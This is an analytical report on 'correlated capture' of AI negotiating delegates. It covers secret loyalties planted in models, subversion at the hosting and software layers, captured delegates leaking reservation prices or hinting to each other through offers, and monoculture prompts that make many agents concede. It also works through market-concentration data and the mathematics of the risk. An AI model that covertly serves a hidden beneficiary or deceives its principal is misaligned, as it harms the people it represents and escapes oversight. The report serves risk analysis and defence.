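# Reliance on a Few Providers of AI Negotiating Delegates: Correlated Capture and Defences Through Vendor Diversity

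## What is an AI delegate, and what does it mean for its provider to be captured?

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates on someone's behalf and can agree terms for them. Its principal is the person, firm or group it negotiates for, and the counterparty is the other side. The provider is the company that supplies the delegate, the model underneath it, or both. A provider is captured when someone covertly makes its delegates serve a party other than their principals. Someone could do this by bribing or infiltrating the provider, or because they already run it. If a few companies come to supply most delegates, many principals will depend on the same firms, unlike the clients of independent solicitors or estate agents. Capture is correlated when it affects many negotiations together because their delegates share a provider or some other dependency.

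If a buyer would pay at most $500 for a used bicycle and the seller would accept no less than $400, these figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The $100 gap is the surplus, the total gain from the sale, and the price determines how they divide it. At $450, each gains $50.

Now suppose the buyer uses a captured delegate and the seller is the beneficiary, the party the delegate secretly favours. The delegate agrees to $453 when it could have got $450. The $3 it gives away is the tilt. The buyer loses 6% of its gain from the deal, but the price rises by less than 1% and is still far below the $500 the buyer was ready to pay. The receipt looks normal because it doesn't show the price an honest delegate would have reached.

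The buyer can also lose money if their reservation price leaks. The delegate has to know this figure to bargain well, and a seller who learned it could hold out for close to $500. A leak can therefore cost the buyer more than the tilt in this example, even if the delegate bargains faithfully afterwards.

### Delegates, advisers and coaches

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares three forms of AI help with bargaining, two of which leave the decision with the user. The Advisor recommends an offer or a reply, with reasons, and the user may change it before sending it. The Coach comments on a move after the user has drafted it. The Delegate composes the move and makes it, and the user can read its reasons but cannot veto or alter what it does.

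In the experiment, 243 participants in 81 groups of three traded coloured chips. The researchers gave each player different private values for the colours, so a well-chosen swap could leave both traders richer. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to trade. Every group played three games in random order, one with each form of AI help, and players chose on each turn whether to use it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three forms. The researchers compared these groups with 72 groups from an earlier study that had played without AI and achieved, on average, 53.7% of the maximum possible surplus.

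Asked which form of help they would want in another game, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. However, they gained most in games with the Delegate, where group surplus was 8.4 percentage points higher than in all-human groups, compared with 2.6 points higher with the Coach and 0.6 with the Advisor. The Delegate's result is only suggestive, because its p-value rose from .033 to .10 after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

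Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it, and only 30.5% of those who consulted the Coach altered their offer afterwards. The explanation fits some of the data less well, since accepted offers from the Advisor created almost as much joint surplus as those from the Delegate. The larger difference was in offers people made without help. These were better in the Delegate games, though the researchers concede that stronger bargainers may have chosen to play by hand there. The time limit also favoured the Delegate, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than ten of them to respond, leaving Advisor and Coach users less time to read and revise.

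None of the delegates in the experiment was captured, so it measures the possible benefits of delegation but not the possible harm from capture. If the gains hold up outside a chip game, principals will have a reason to hand over the final decision, and they would then lose the chance to notice a poor offer. But reviewing each offer may not protect them much. Players sent the Advisor's offers unchanged about 70% of the time, and when they did intervene, they tended to be cautious about the size of the trade. A person who reviews offers this way would probably stop an absurd price but let a price of $453 through.

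### What people want delegates for

The fullest description of a delegate at work is in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research group Forethought. The principal tells the delegate openly what they want. The delegate reads the background documents, asks about anything it is unsure of, chooses a bargaining strategy, and comes back with a proposal and an account of what it would take to get more. It returns earlier if something important comes up that it cannot judge on the principal's behalf. The two sides' delegates communicate through a neutral mediator, a separate system that receives private information from each side and looks for deals without revealing that information to the other. The mediator would be a valuable target for capture because it may learn both sides' reservation prices. Forethought suggests that a trusted third party should run it or, where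 the stakes are higher, that it should have transparent code and cryptographic security.

Forethought proposes starting with matters as small as the temperature of an office, and names international diplomacy as an area where the stakes could be very high and adoption slow. Some delegates might represent a group or coalition instead of one person. Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes uses does not yet exist, and that no one knows how to align a system deeply with a principal's interests rather than just have it please the principal in the short term.

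People will probably use AI delegates first in commerce. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to adopt these agents in markets where they already hire human agents or rely on large matching platforms, such as real estate, job search and freelance hiring. Delegates are attractive partly because they could make up for a user's inexperience. A family may buy a home once in a decade from someone whose agent sells homes every week, and a delegate that draws on millions of transactions could close that gap. But the family's inexperience would also make it hard for them to judge whether the delegate had done well.

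Other proposals extend to public life. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a personal advocate that bargains over the side effects of other people's actions. A delivery lorry would be charged more to enter a street where a child has asthma, and the agents of 10,000 residents would combine to name a single price for a factory's extra emissions. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation, diplomacy between national AI projects, and norms for settling space. Obadia (2026), the thesis for a programme in this area at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes AI agents as "our faithful representatives".

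When groups with rival values negotiate over building in a neighbourhood or the rules of a shared institution, the surplus is not a sum of money. A group's reservation price is the worst set of rules it would still agree to live under, and a tilt may be a single clause or exception. Such a tilt would be harder to recognise than three dollars on the price of a bicycle, because there is no going rate to compare it with.

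### Where a delegate can be turned, and by whom

A delegate is built from several layers, often supplied by different companies. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish providers that build their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from those that customise other companies' models for a particular use, such as Harvey and Sierra. Four of these layers matter for capture.

| Layer | What it does in a negotiation | Who usually controls it | Whom a hidden change can reach |
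|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the offers, replies and judgements | The model's developer | Principals of every delegate that runs on the model |
| Hosting | Runs the model and carries its messages | The developer or a cloud company | Everyone whose negotiations pass through those machines |
| Agent software | Gives the model memory and tools, and decides when to consult the principal | The firm that sells the delegate | That firm's customers |
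| Instructions | Tell the model whom it represents and what to seek | The seller, and partly the principal | One product, or a single principal |

The brand a principal sees usually belongs to the upper layers. Two firms with different names and software may use the same model, and a principal who switched between them would still be exposed to anything wrong with that model.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering with a model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, which its makers can detect fairly easily by measuring performance. Subversion makes it advance the attacker's interests while otherwise working as before. A sabotaged delegate would bargain badly against everyone. Capture of the model layer is subversion, because the delegate still bargains well but uses part of its skill for the beneficiary.

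The provider's owners and managers have the easiest access, because they decide how the company trains and runs its models and can present a hidden change as routine work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which considers secret loyalties as a way to seize political power, ranks leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. The ranking may not fully apply to ordinary commerce, because a provider could lose its clients if its favouritism came to light. That gives its owners a strong reason to refrain, which outsiders don't have.

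An employee with the right access could capture a provider alone, for money or out of conviction. Outside intruders could also do it, and Banerjee and Aarne put nation states first on their list of those who might try. A counterparty could also pay for the capture. An insurer or a large landlord may negotiate with delegates from the same provider thousands of times a year, so a small advantage in each negotiation would be worth a lot to it, while each customer would have little reason to look for the loss.

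Some delegates have a conflict of interest from the start, even without a bribe. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, in its summary of the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, contrasts the "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform supplies to its visitors, with the agent that users bring themselves. A platform that also earns money from sellers has a reason to make the delegates it lends to buyers favour the sellers. Whether this counts as capture depends on what the platform tells the buyers.

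### Error, weak bargaining and open favouritism

When a principal gets $47 where $50 was possible, the delegate may have misunderstood what the principal wanted, rather than being captured. Shahidi and colleagues say such failures arise because people cannot state their preferences completely and because an agent may misread the preferences they do state. The risk grows with the number of things the principal cares about. Someone selling a home mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else.

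The delegate may also have bargained poorly. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, and then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between those agents. They found that principles from human negotiation theory remained crucial even when both sides were machines. A disappointing share of the surplus may therefore be due only to poorly written instructions.

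A captured delegate favours a particular party, while error or weakness in a delegate benefits any counterparty it faces. A captured delegate should therefore do worse against the beneficiary than against another counterparty in the same position, whereas a merely weak one should do about equally badly against both. Capture cannot be distinguished from a single bargain, because error or weakness could also explain the result. It can only be distinguished by comparing many bargains, and an individual principal seldom has many.

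Favouritism can also be open. If a travel delegate's terms state plainly that it puts partner hotels first, the principal can discount its suggestions or go elsewhere. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) relies on the same distinction. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as those in a developer's published model specification, but they cannot address a loyalty that stays hidden.

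### Secret loyalty

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), the accompanying post by the same researchers, has the fuller definition. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and when operators, auditors, users and other affected parties are not told of this during regular operations. The actor might be a state, a corporation or an executive of an AI company. Kwon and colleagues call this actor "the principal", but in a negotiation the principal is the client, so this report uses "beneficiary" instead.

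Some cases depend on whether the definition requires intention. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its origin. If that is right, the case falls outside the post's definition, which requires intention, but not clearly outside the one in the paper's abstract, which does not mention it. Intention matters for blame and prevention, but it would matter less to a principal whose delegate similarly deferred to its maker's interests during a negotiation.

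Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty is active. It runs from narrow, where the loyalty stays dormant until a particular signal appears, to broad, where the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help the beneficiary. Action-space breadth is how freely the model then acts, from one fixed action to whatever it judges would serve the beneficiary best. A delegate at the narrow end of both might accept one particular clause whenever one particular company proposed it. A delegate at the broad end of both would work out for itself which negotiations affected the beneficiary's interests and choose a reasonable-looking concession in each.

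Researchers have already built narrow versions in the laboratory. According to the post, it is an open question whether current methods can produce the broad kind. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker across diverse situations, but might soon acquire both. A disloyal delegate may not need to scheme so broadly. Its ordinary work already consists of identifying the counterparty, estimating what each side will accept and choosing when to concede, so it could favour one beneficiary using skills the provider trained for honest reasons.

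Capture also includes more than secret loyalty, which is a property of the model. Even if the model has no secret loyalty, an intruder at the hosting layer could pass the user's reservation prices to the other side, or a software firm could put a hidden instruction into its product. Inspecting the model would not reveal either.

### A thousand bargains

Suppose that 1,000 principals each send a delegate into one bargain like the bicycle sale, where every bargain has a surplus of 100 units. An honest delegate secures 50 units for its principal. A captured delegate gives up 3 of those to the beneficiary, leaving its principal with 47. If all the delegates are honest, the principals together gain 50,000 units. If all are captured, they gain 47,000 and the beneficiary collects 3,000, although each principal loses only 3.

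These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the tilt of a captured delegate in real negotiations. They are also simplified, because real bargains differ in size and an honest delegate does not settle at exactly 50 every time. A tilt of 3 is small enough that every deal still goes through, but a larger one would cause some deals to collapse.

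## How concentrated is the supply of AI delegates?

In the example of a thousand bargains, one act of capture could reach every principal only if all their delegates depended on the same provider. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, studied the market for AI agents in 2026. Its opinion of 17 July, *Avis n° 26-A-05*, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market in May.

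The Autorité de la concurrence's "AI agents" include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar assistants, which people use for far more than negotiating. When it published its opinion, agents that could complete a purchase were not yet available in France. Its English summary, *AI agents*, mentions price negotiation only as a possible future use. The 84% therefore describes the companies best placed to supply delegates, rather than an existing market for them.

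### What the 84% counts

The figure comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app and website use. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) gives the individual shares at the end of May: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), this measure counts unique users across mobile apps and the web. It therefore gives someone who asks for one recipe a month the same weight as a purchasing manager who runs fifty negotiations.

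The American Bazaar bases the shares on outside estimates of over 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which probably double-counts people who use two assistants. Google claims more than 900 million monthly users for Gemini. If Google is right and the other numbers hold, Gemini's share would be about 34% and the three companies together would have about 86%, so concentration would hardly change.

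Which companies lead the market depends on the measure. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. By this measure, Claude, which has many of its users on the web, drops out of the top three and DeepSeek takes its place. The market is concentrated by either measure.

Neither measure shows how many negotiations each provider handles or how much those negotiations are worth. Figures for apps and websites may not include companies that connect their purchasing software directly to a model through an API, or people who use an assistant inside another product, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Word.

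Ranking providers by the value of their negotiations instead of the number could reverse the order. Suppose one provider's delegates handle 80 small purchases with a surplus of $100 each, while another's handle 20 business contracts with a surplus of $1,000 each. The first provider has 80% of the negotiations, but the second has 71% of the surplus and may be the better target for a bribe.

User counts are still a reasonable guide to where people will find their first delegate, because the big AI companies can offer an agent to people who already use their assistants. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, George Colville (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026.

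### The concentration index

Economists often summarise a market's concentration in one number, the sum of the squared shares. This is the concentration index, H, which competition lawyers know as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If the providers' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, then

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is close to 0 when there are many small providers and equals 1 when there is only one. If three providers handle 60%, 25% and 15% of all negotiations, then H = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445.

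H is also the chance that two negotiations picked at random depend on the same provider. The chance that both use the largest is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the other two providers add 6.25% and 2.25%. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same concentration. The result here is about 2.2, so this three-provider market is almost as concentrated as a market with two equal-sized providers.

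| Market | Shares | H | Equivalent number of equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty equal providers | 5% each | 0.05 | 20 |
| Three equal providers | 33.3% each | 0.33 | 3 |
| Illustrative market | 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.445 | 2.2 |
| Assistants by users, May 2026 | 46.4%, 27.7%, 10.3%, others | 0.30–0.32 | 3.2–3.3 |

The last row is a range because the remaining 15.6% could belong to many tiny assistants or to a couple of larger ones. How that share is divided makes little difference, since squaring gives small shares very little weight. By this measure, the real market in May was less concentrated than the illustrative one, mainly because ChatGPT's share was below 60%.

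### Many brands on one model

H depends on what counts as a provider, and counting brands can badly understate concentration because some products run on other companies' models. The Autorité de la concurrence gives several examples. Perplexity uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Amazon's shopping assistant uses Anthropic's Claude as well as Amazon's own models, and Apple has turned to Google's Gemini for its new version of Siri. Amazon and Apple probably had the money to rely on their own models alone, so the practice isn't limited to start-ups.

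If twenty brands of delegate each have 5% of the market, H is 0.05 when counted by brand. If twelve of those brands run on one developer's model, five on a second's and three on a third's, the shares by model are 60%, 25% and 15%, and H is 0.445. A principal who switched from one of the twelve brands to one of the other nineteen at random would have a 58% chance of staying on the same developer's model.

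Sensor Tower's figures are shares for assistants, not for the models they run on. Some of the 15.6% outside the top three probably belongs to products that run on OpenAI's, Google's or Anthropic's models, so the combined share of these companies' models may be higher than 84%.

The cloud companies that host models add another shared dependency. Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than 100 models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, so delegates with different brands and models may still run on the same company's machines. Conversely, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer who switched clouds could keep the same model without thinking about it.

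Some businesses use many models. Veolia, a French water and waste company, reportedly uses nearly all the general-purpose models on Bedrock for translation, image generation and internal research. A delegate built on many models would depend less on any one developer, but the principal could not tell from its brand which model had handled a particular negotiation.

A company that accesses a model through an API has little control over it. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that the developer controls the model's performance, updates and prices, and that the company cannot fix faults in the model. Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. All foreign products that relied on those models, whatever their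 brand, would have lost access at the same time.

### Easy to enter, hard to grow

The same arrangement makes it easy to start selling delegates. A new company can rent a model or download an open-weight one, and it pays for computing roughly in proportion to its customers' use. It can then concentrate on the product's design or on a specialism such as law. Adapting a model to a specialism requires suitable data and people to label it, but costs much less than training a model from scratch.

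Winning many users is harder. Gemini can come preinstalled on Android, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners use. Microsoft puts Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta puts its assistant into WhatsApp, which has three billion users. People can try these assistants without looking for them, whereas a newcomer has to persuade each user to seek out its product. One company told the Autorité de la concurrence that access to users, rather than model quality, was often the main obstacle.

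Large providers also learn from their users' conversations, which can show what people want and whether an answer satisfied them. This helps the providers improve their products and attract more users. Google also benefits from its search engine, and the biggest companies can pay publishers for material. The authority thinks this barrier is strongest for general assistants and weaker in professional work, where access to the client's records may matter more. A specialist delegate for freight contracts might therefore have a better chance than a general one for consumers.

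Training a model is a large one-off cost, but the cost of running it, called inference, rises with every request and can end up far higher. Agents cost more to run because they work in many steps and may use up to 1,000 times as much text as an ordinary request. The opinion cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that an AI answer cost about 4 cents in 2023, while a complex task organised by an agent would cost $1.20 on average in 2026. A delegate that exchanges many offers would probably cost closer to the second figure. Newcomers without data centres often have to buy computing power from competitors, and even Anthropic buys it from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the rival assistant Grok.

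Switching is also hard for users. An assistant gives more suitable answers when it remembers earlier conversations, and a user who leaves may lose that history and any standing instructions. The loss would matter more with a delegate, which might have learned over several years what its principal accepts, refuses and regrets. A replacement would have to ask again or bargain with less information. Businesses also have to retrain staff and reconnect their software, and some have contracts that run for several years.

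Anthropic and Google now offer tools that import the information another assistant has about a user. The user asks the old assistant for a summary and pastes it into the new one. The Autorité de la concurrence, which recommends making such data easier to move, notes that a provider could block the request with a hidden instruction to its assistant. The tools also help only with a complete switch, since they do not keep two assistants up to date for someone who uses both.

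Other features of the market help newcomers. Many people already use several assistants, partly because the basic versions are free. Assistants also lack the direct network effects of social media, where people join because their friends are there. However, using several assistants does not show that one could easily replace another, because people may use them for different tasks, such as writing and shopping.

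The authority does not think any company has secured control of the market for shopping through agents, because it is still at an early stage. Many consumers are not ready for it either. In a survey by Fevad, the French e-commerce association, 57% cited wanting to keep full control as a reason for not letting an agent buy for them. If they change their minds in the next few years, the assistants already on their phones will have an advantage.

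### Will the concentration last?

The Open Markets Institute expects a few companies to end up controlling most people's agents unless governments intervene. Colville sets out the argument in an essay accompanying the institute's November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. The companies want a single assistant to handle shopping, travel, public services and messages. Google, Microsoft and Meta already own many of the products that such an assistant needs, and they can connect their own agents to these products more closely than a rival could. Colville lists 29 products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. People may find it hard to leave an agent once they have given it their data and connected it to their accounts.

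Colville warns of a "real risk" of monopoly or oligopoly but does not say by what date or at what market share the forecast would count as correct. Measured by users, three companies already had most of the market in May, so the forecast is mainly about whether they, or others like them, can become hard to displace.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre that warns against regulating AI markets too early, thinks this unlikely. Its paper *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* argues that market shares are a poor guide in an industry that changes so fast. ChatGPT had about 86% of worldwide chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, but about 65% in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic became major companies despite the data and distribution that Google and Meta already had. ICLE also cites heavy investment in new firms, weak network effects, and uses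 so varied that one company is unlikely to dominate them all.

ICLE's best example against the power of default placement is Meta AI. Despite its prominent position in WhatsApp, it had about 0.2% of chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025 and less than 1% in January 2026. The placement clearly failed if these figures include conversations with Meta AI inside WhatsApp, but if they cover only visits to chatbot websites, they would miss most of the use that the placement was meant to encourage.

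Sensor Tower's data give some support to both sides. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, reports that Claude's share of US users rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May 2026, although it has no phone operating system or office suite of its own. In March, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at a rate about 200% above average. Many of them appear to have moved to Claude, which suggests that people will change provider quickly when it does something they dislike. But Huang attributes Gemini's growth partly to its place in Android and Google's other services, which is the advantage that worries Colville.

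ICLE's evidence shows that the leader can lose market share, but correlated capture depends on how many negotiations share a provider at any one time. If the company holding 60% of the market changed every two years, competition would be fierce, but H would still be at least 0.36. Users who left ChatGPT for Gemini or Claude made the market less concentrated, but they stayed within the same three companies. ICLE could therefore be right that the market is competitive while a large share of principals remains exposed to a single provider.

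Competition also works less well against capture than against other kinds of bad behaviour. Colville argues that companies treat customers better when those customers can easily leave. The Americans who uninstalled ChatGPT in March knew about OpenAI's agreement, whereas a principal who unknowingly loses $3 on a bicycle has no reason to switch providers. Fear of losing customers may deter a provider's owners, but it would not reveal a scheme already under way.

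ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper about the European Union's Digital Markets Act, concedes that cloud computing is highly concentrated and that large companies control important data and routes to users. Its optimism also depends on investors continuing to fund new firms. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a financial crash like those in railway history could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals. A market that looks open while money is plentiful could then quickly become concentrated.

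The most useful evidence would be the share of negotiations that depend on each developer's models, by number and by value, over several years. A steady fall in H, calculated from those shares, would support ICLE's view. Growth in the number of brands would support it less if most of them used the same few models. Data on how often users switch delegates would also help, especially for people with several years of stored history. If they switched about as readily as new users, lock-in would be weaker than Colville fears.

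On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants. Researchers may soon be able to test how much default placement matters by comparing the growth of rival assistants in Europe with their growth in countries where Meta is free to exclude them. If access to WhatsApp makes a large difference, the companies that own the main messaging services and phone systems will probably have a lasting advantage in supplying delegates. Otherwise, a newcomer with a better delegate may not need their permission to grow.

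## Why is one captured provider worse than many separately corrupted agents?

Someone who wanted to influence 600 house sales could try to bribe the human agent on one side of each sale. That would take 600 separate offers, and any of the agents could report theirs to the police. If each agent had just a 1% chance of doing so, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one did. If all 600 principals used delegates from one provider, a single bribe might be enough.

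### The prize grows with market share

In the example of a thousand bargains, each captured delegate passes 3 units to the beneficiary, so capturing a provider with 60% of the bargains would bring in 1,800 units, and capturing one with 5% would bring in 150. Suppose that capturing either would cost 1,000 units, counting the bribe, the technical work and the risk of punishment. The larger provider would then yield a profit of 800 units and the smaller a loss of 850. In the illustrative market with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, only the largest provider is worth capturing, since the others would bring in 750 and 450.

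This argument holds only if the cost of capture rises more slowly than market share. That seems likely when the attacker bribes an employee. The same hidden change to a model can reach 50 clients or 600, and an engineer has no obvious reason to ask for twelve times as much money at a company with twelve times as many users. It is less clear when the attacker bribes a provider's owners, because the owners of a larger provider would be risking a larger business.

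*On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) applies similar reasoning to malicious software. For years criminals concentrated on Microsoft's Windows, while Apple's Mac OS had a reputation for being free of malware. The paper cites a formal model of two equally vulnerable systems in which attackers would ignore Mac OS until it had at least a sixth of the market, so better security at Apple need not explain the difference. The paper offers such cases as illustrations and does not claim that concentration always has this effect.

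Dividing the market among ten equal providers would reduce the gain from capturing any one of them to 300 units. If capturing a provider cost 1,000 units, none would be worth capturing. If it cost 200, all ten would be, and an attacker with enough money could capture the whole market for 2,000 units and collect 3,000. The deterrent also weakens as people delegate more. With a million delegated bargains instead of a thousand, capturing even a provider with 5% of them would yield 150,000 units. Keeping the gain from capturing each provider below 1,000 units would then take more than 3,000 equal providers.

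A counterparty may also be able to exploit many delegates without capturing their provider. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a "monoculture collapse", in which one malicious prompt causes the same failure in every agent built on a particular model. The paper deals with agents inside a single organisation, and its example is five fraud-detection agents that all miss the same scheme, so that their agreement looks like confirmation. Similarly, a seller who found wording that made one buyer's delegate concede could use it on every other buyer with the same model. Asking a second copy of the model to check the deal would be little help.

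### The same average loss, spread differently

Suppose every provider has the same chance, p, of being captured. For each provider i, with market share sᵢ, let Xᵢ equal 1 if someone captures it and 0 otherwise. The captured fraction of all bargains is then

F = s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + … + sₙXₙ

Each Xᵢ has an average of p and the shares add up to 1, so F also has an average of p, however concentrated the market is. If p is 5%, capture will on average affect 50 of the principals' 1,000 bargains and make them lose 150 units, whether they all use one provider or use 1,000 agents that could be corrupted separately.

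Concentration changes how far the result is likely to be from the average. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between the capture of any two providers, their covariance is r × p(1 − p). To get the variance of F, we weight each provider's variance by its squared share, weight each pair's covariance by the product of the two shares, and add everything up:

Var(F) = p(1 − p)[Σ sᵢ² + r Σ sᵢsⱼ], where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j

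The sum of the squared shares is H. Together, the two sums contain every product of two shares, and these add up to (s₁ + … + sₙ)², which is 1. The second sum must therefore be 1 − H, which gives

Var(F) = p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)]

The table shows the standard deviation, the square root of this variance, as a number of bargains out of 1,000. The average in every case is 50.

| Who supplies the delegates | H | Standard deviation if r = 0 | Standard deviation if r = 0.2 |
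|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 218 | 218 |
| Three providers with 60%, 25% and 15% | 0.445 | 145 | 163 |
| Ten equal providers | 0.1 | 69 | 115 |
| 1,000 separate agents | 0.001 | 7 | 98 |

If captures are independent, adding providers can bring the standard deviation close to zero. If they are correlated, the standard deviation stays above a minimum that depends on r. As H approaches 0, the expression in square brackets approaches r, so with r at 0.2 the standard deviation stays above 97 bargains no matter how many providers there are.

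The correlation comes from common causes, such as a cloud company that hosts several providers or a contractor that works for all of them. Adding an eleventh provider on the same cloud would not reduce this risk. Similar answers from two companies' models would be only indirect evidence of a high r, because the models could make the same mistakes without depending on anyone who could corrupt both.

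### Votes and coalitions

If a principal loses 3 units when its bargain is captured, it loses the same 3 units whether or not 599 other principals do too. Concentration then makes the total loss less predictable, but not larger on average. But in a vote, the damage depends on whether enough members are affected together to change the result.

Suppose each of a housing association's 1,000 members sends a delegate to vote on a contract with a builder. Of the honest delegates, 40% would support it, and all captured delegates vote in favour. If a fraction c of the delegates is captured, support is 0.4(1 − c) + c, or 0.4 + 0.6c, which exceeds one half when c is greater than one-sixth. Corrupting 50 delegates separately would raise support to 43%, and the contract would still fail. Capturing a provider that supplies 25% of the delegates would raise it to 55%, and capturing one that supplies 60%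 would raise it to 76%.

The next table compares the chances of different degrees of capture when p is 5% and captures are independent. Each separate agent in the last column also has a 5% chance of being captured.

| Event | One provider | 60%, 25% and 15% | Ten equal providers | 1,000 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone captures at least one | 5% | 14% | 40% | Almost certain |
| Capture reaches more than one-sixth of members | 5% | 10% | 9% | Almost impossible |
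| Capture reaches more than half of members | 5% | 5% | About 3 in a million | Almost impossible |

In the three-provider market, an attacker can reach most members only by capturing the largest provider, which has a 5% chance of happening. With ten equal providers, the attacker would have to capture at least six. But ten providers give the attacker more targets, so the chance of at least one capture rises from 14% to 40%.

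Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many delegates the beneficiary needs. Ten providers offer excellent protection if it needs a majority, but hardly any extra protection in the housing vote, where one-sixth is enough. They increase the risk if one captured delegate can do the damage. For example, tenants who bargain together with a landlord may all know the lowest offer they would accept, and any one of their delegates could reveal it. Similarly, a beneficiary that wants to block an agreement needs only one delegate if the rules require unanimity. In these cases, a group might be safer choosing one provider carefully than letting every member bring a different one.

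The figure of 3 in a million also depends heavily on the assumption that providers are captured independently. A simple model of a common cause assumes that, with probability r, either all providers are captured or none are, and that otherwise their captures are independent. With r at 0.2, the chance that capture reaches most members in the ten-provider market is about 1%. Even with r at 0.01, it is about 1 in 2,000, nearly 200 times the figure for independent providers.

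### When both sides use the same provider

If both parties to a bargain use delegates and meet at random, H is also the chance that the two delegates come from the same provider. That chance is 44.5% in the market with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, compared with 10% in a market of ten equal providers. It would be about 30% if delegates were distributed like the users of AI assistants in May 2026.

A provider that serves both sides has access to both reservation prices, which are $500 and $400 in the bicycle sale. Someone who captured the provider could choose any price between them without risking the sale.

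Delegates from a captured provider could also take money from both parties. Suppose the capture benefits a delivery company that charges $10 more than its competitors. If only the buyer's delegate is captured, the seller's delegate may object to the extra cost. If both are captured, they can agree to use the company and split the extra $10 evenly, leaving each principal $5 worse off.

Market share understates how many bargains a provider can influence. A provider with 60% of the delegates would be on both sides of 36% of bargains and on one side of another 48%, so it would take part in 84%. A provider with 5% would take part in about 10%.

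Real parties do not meet at random. Consumers might mostly use one provider, while the companies they buy from mostly use another. If the three providers had 60%, 25% and 15% of consumers but 15%, 25% and 60% of sellers, the chance that a consumer and a seller share a provider would fall from 44.5% to about 24%. But two firms in the same trade might both choose the leading specialist, which would put the chance above H.

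The leak also depends on who runs the delegates. If the two parties run copies of the same model on separate machines, the developer does not automatically learn either reservation price, so the captured delegates would have to pass hints to each other in their offers. The market shares of hosting companies may therefore matter more for this risk than the market shares of the models.

### Shared mistakes and deliberate capture

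Most of the wider debate about "algorithmic monoculture", the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm, concerns unintended errors. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of one variety. Computer security specialists adopted the comparison early, and *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) described Microsoft's dominance as a security risk.

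*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an attack or any other shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a list whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently.

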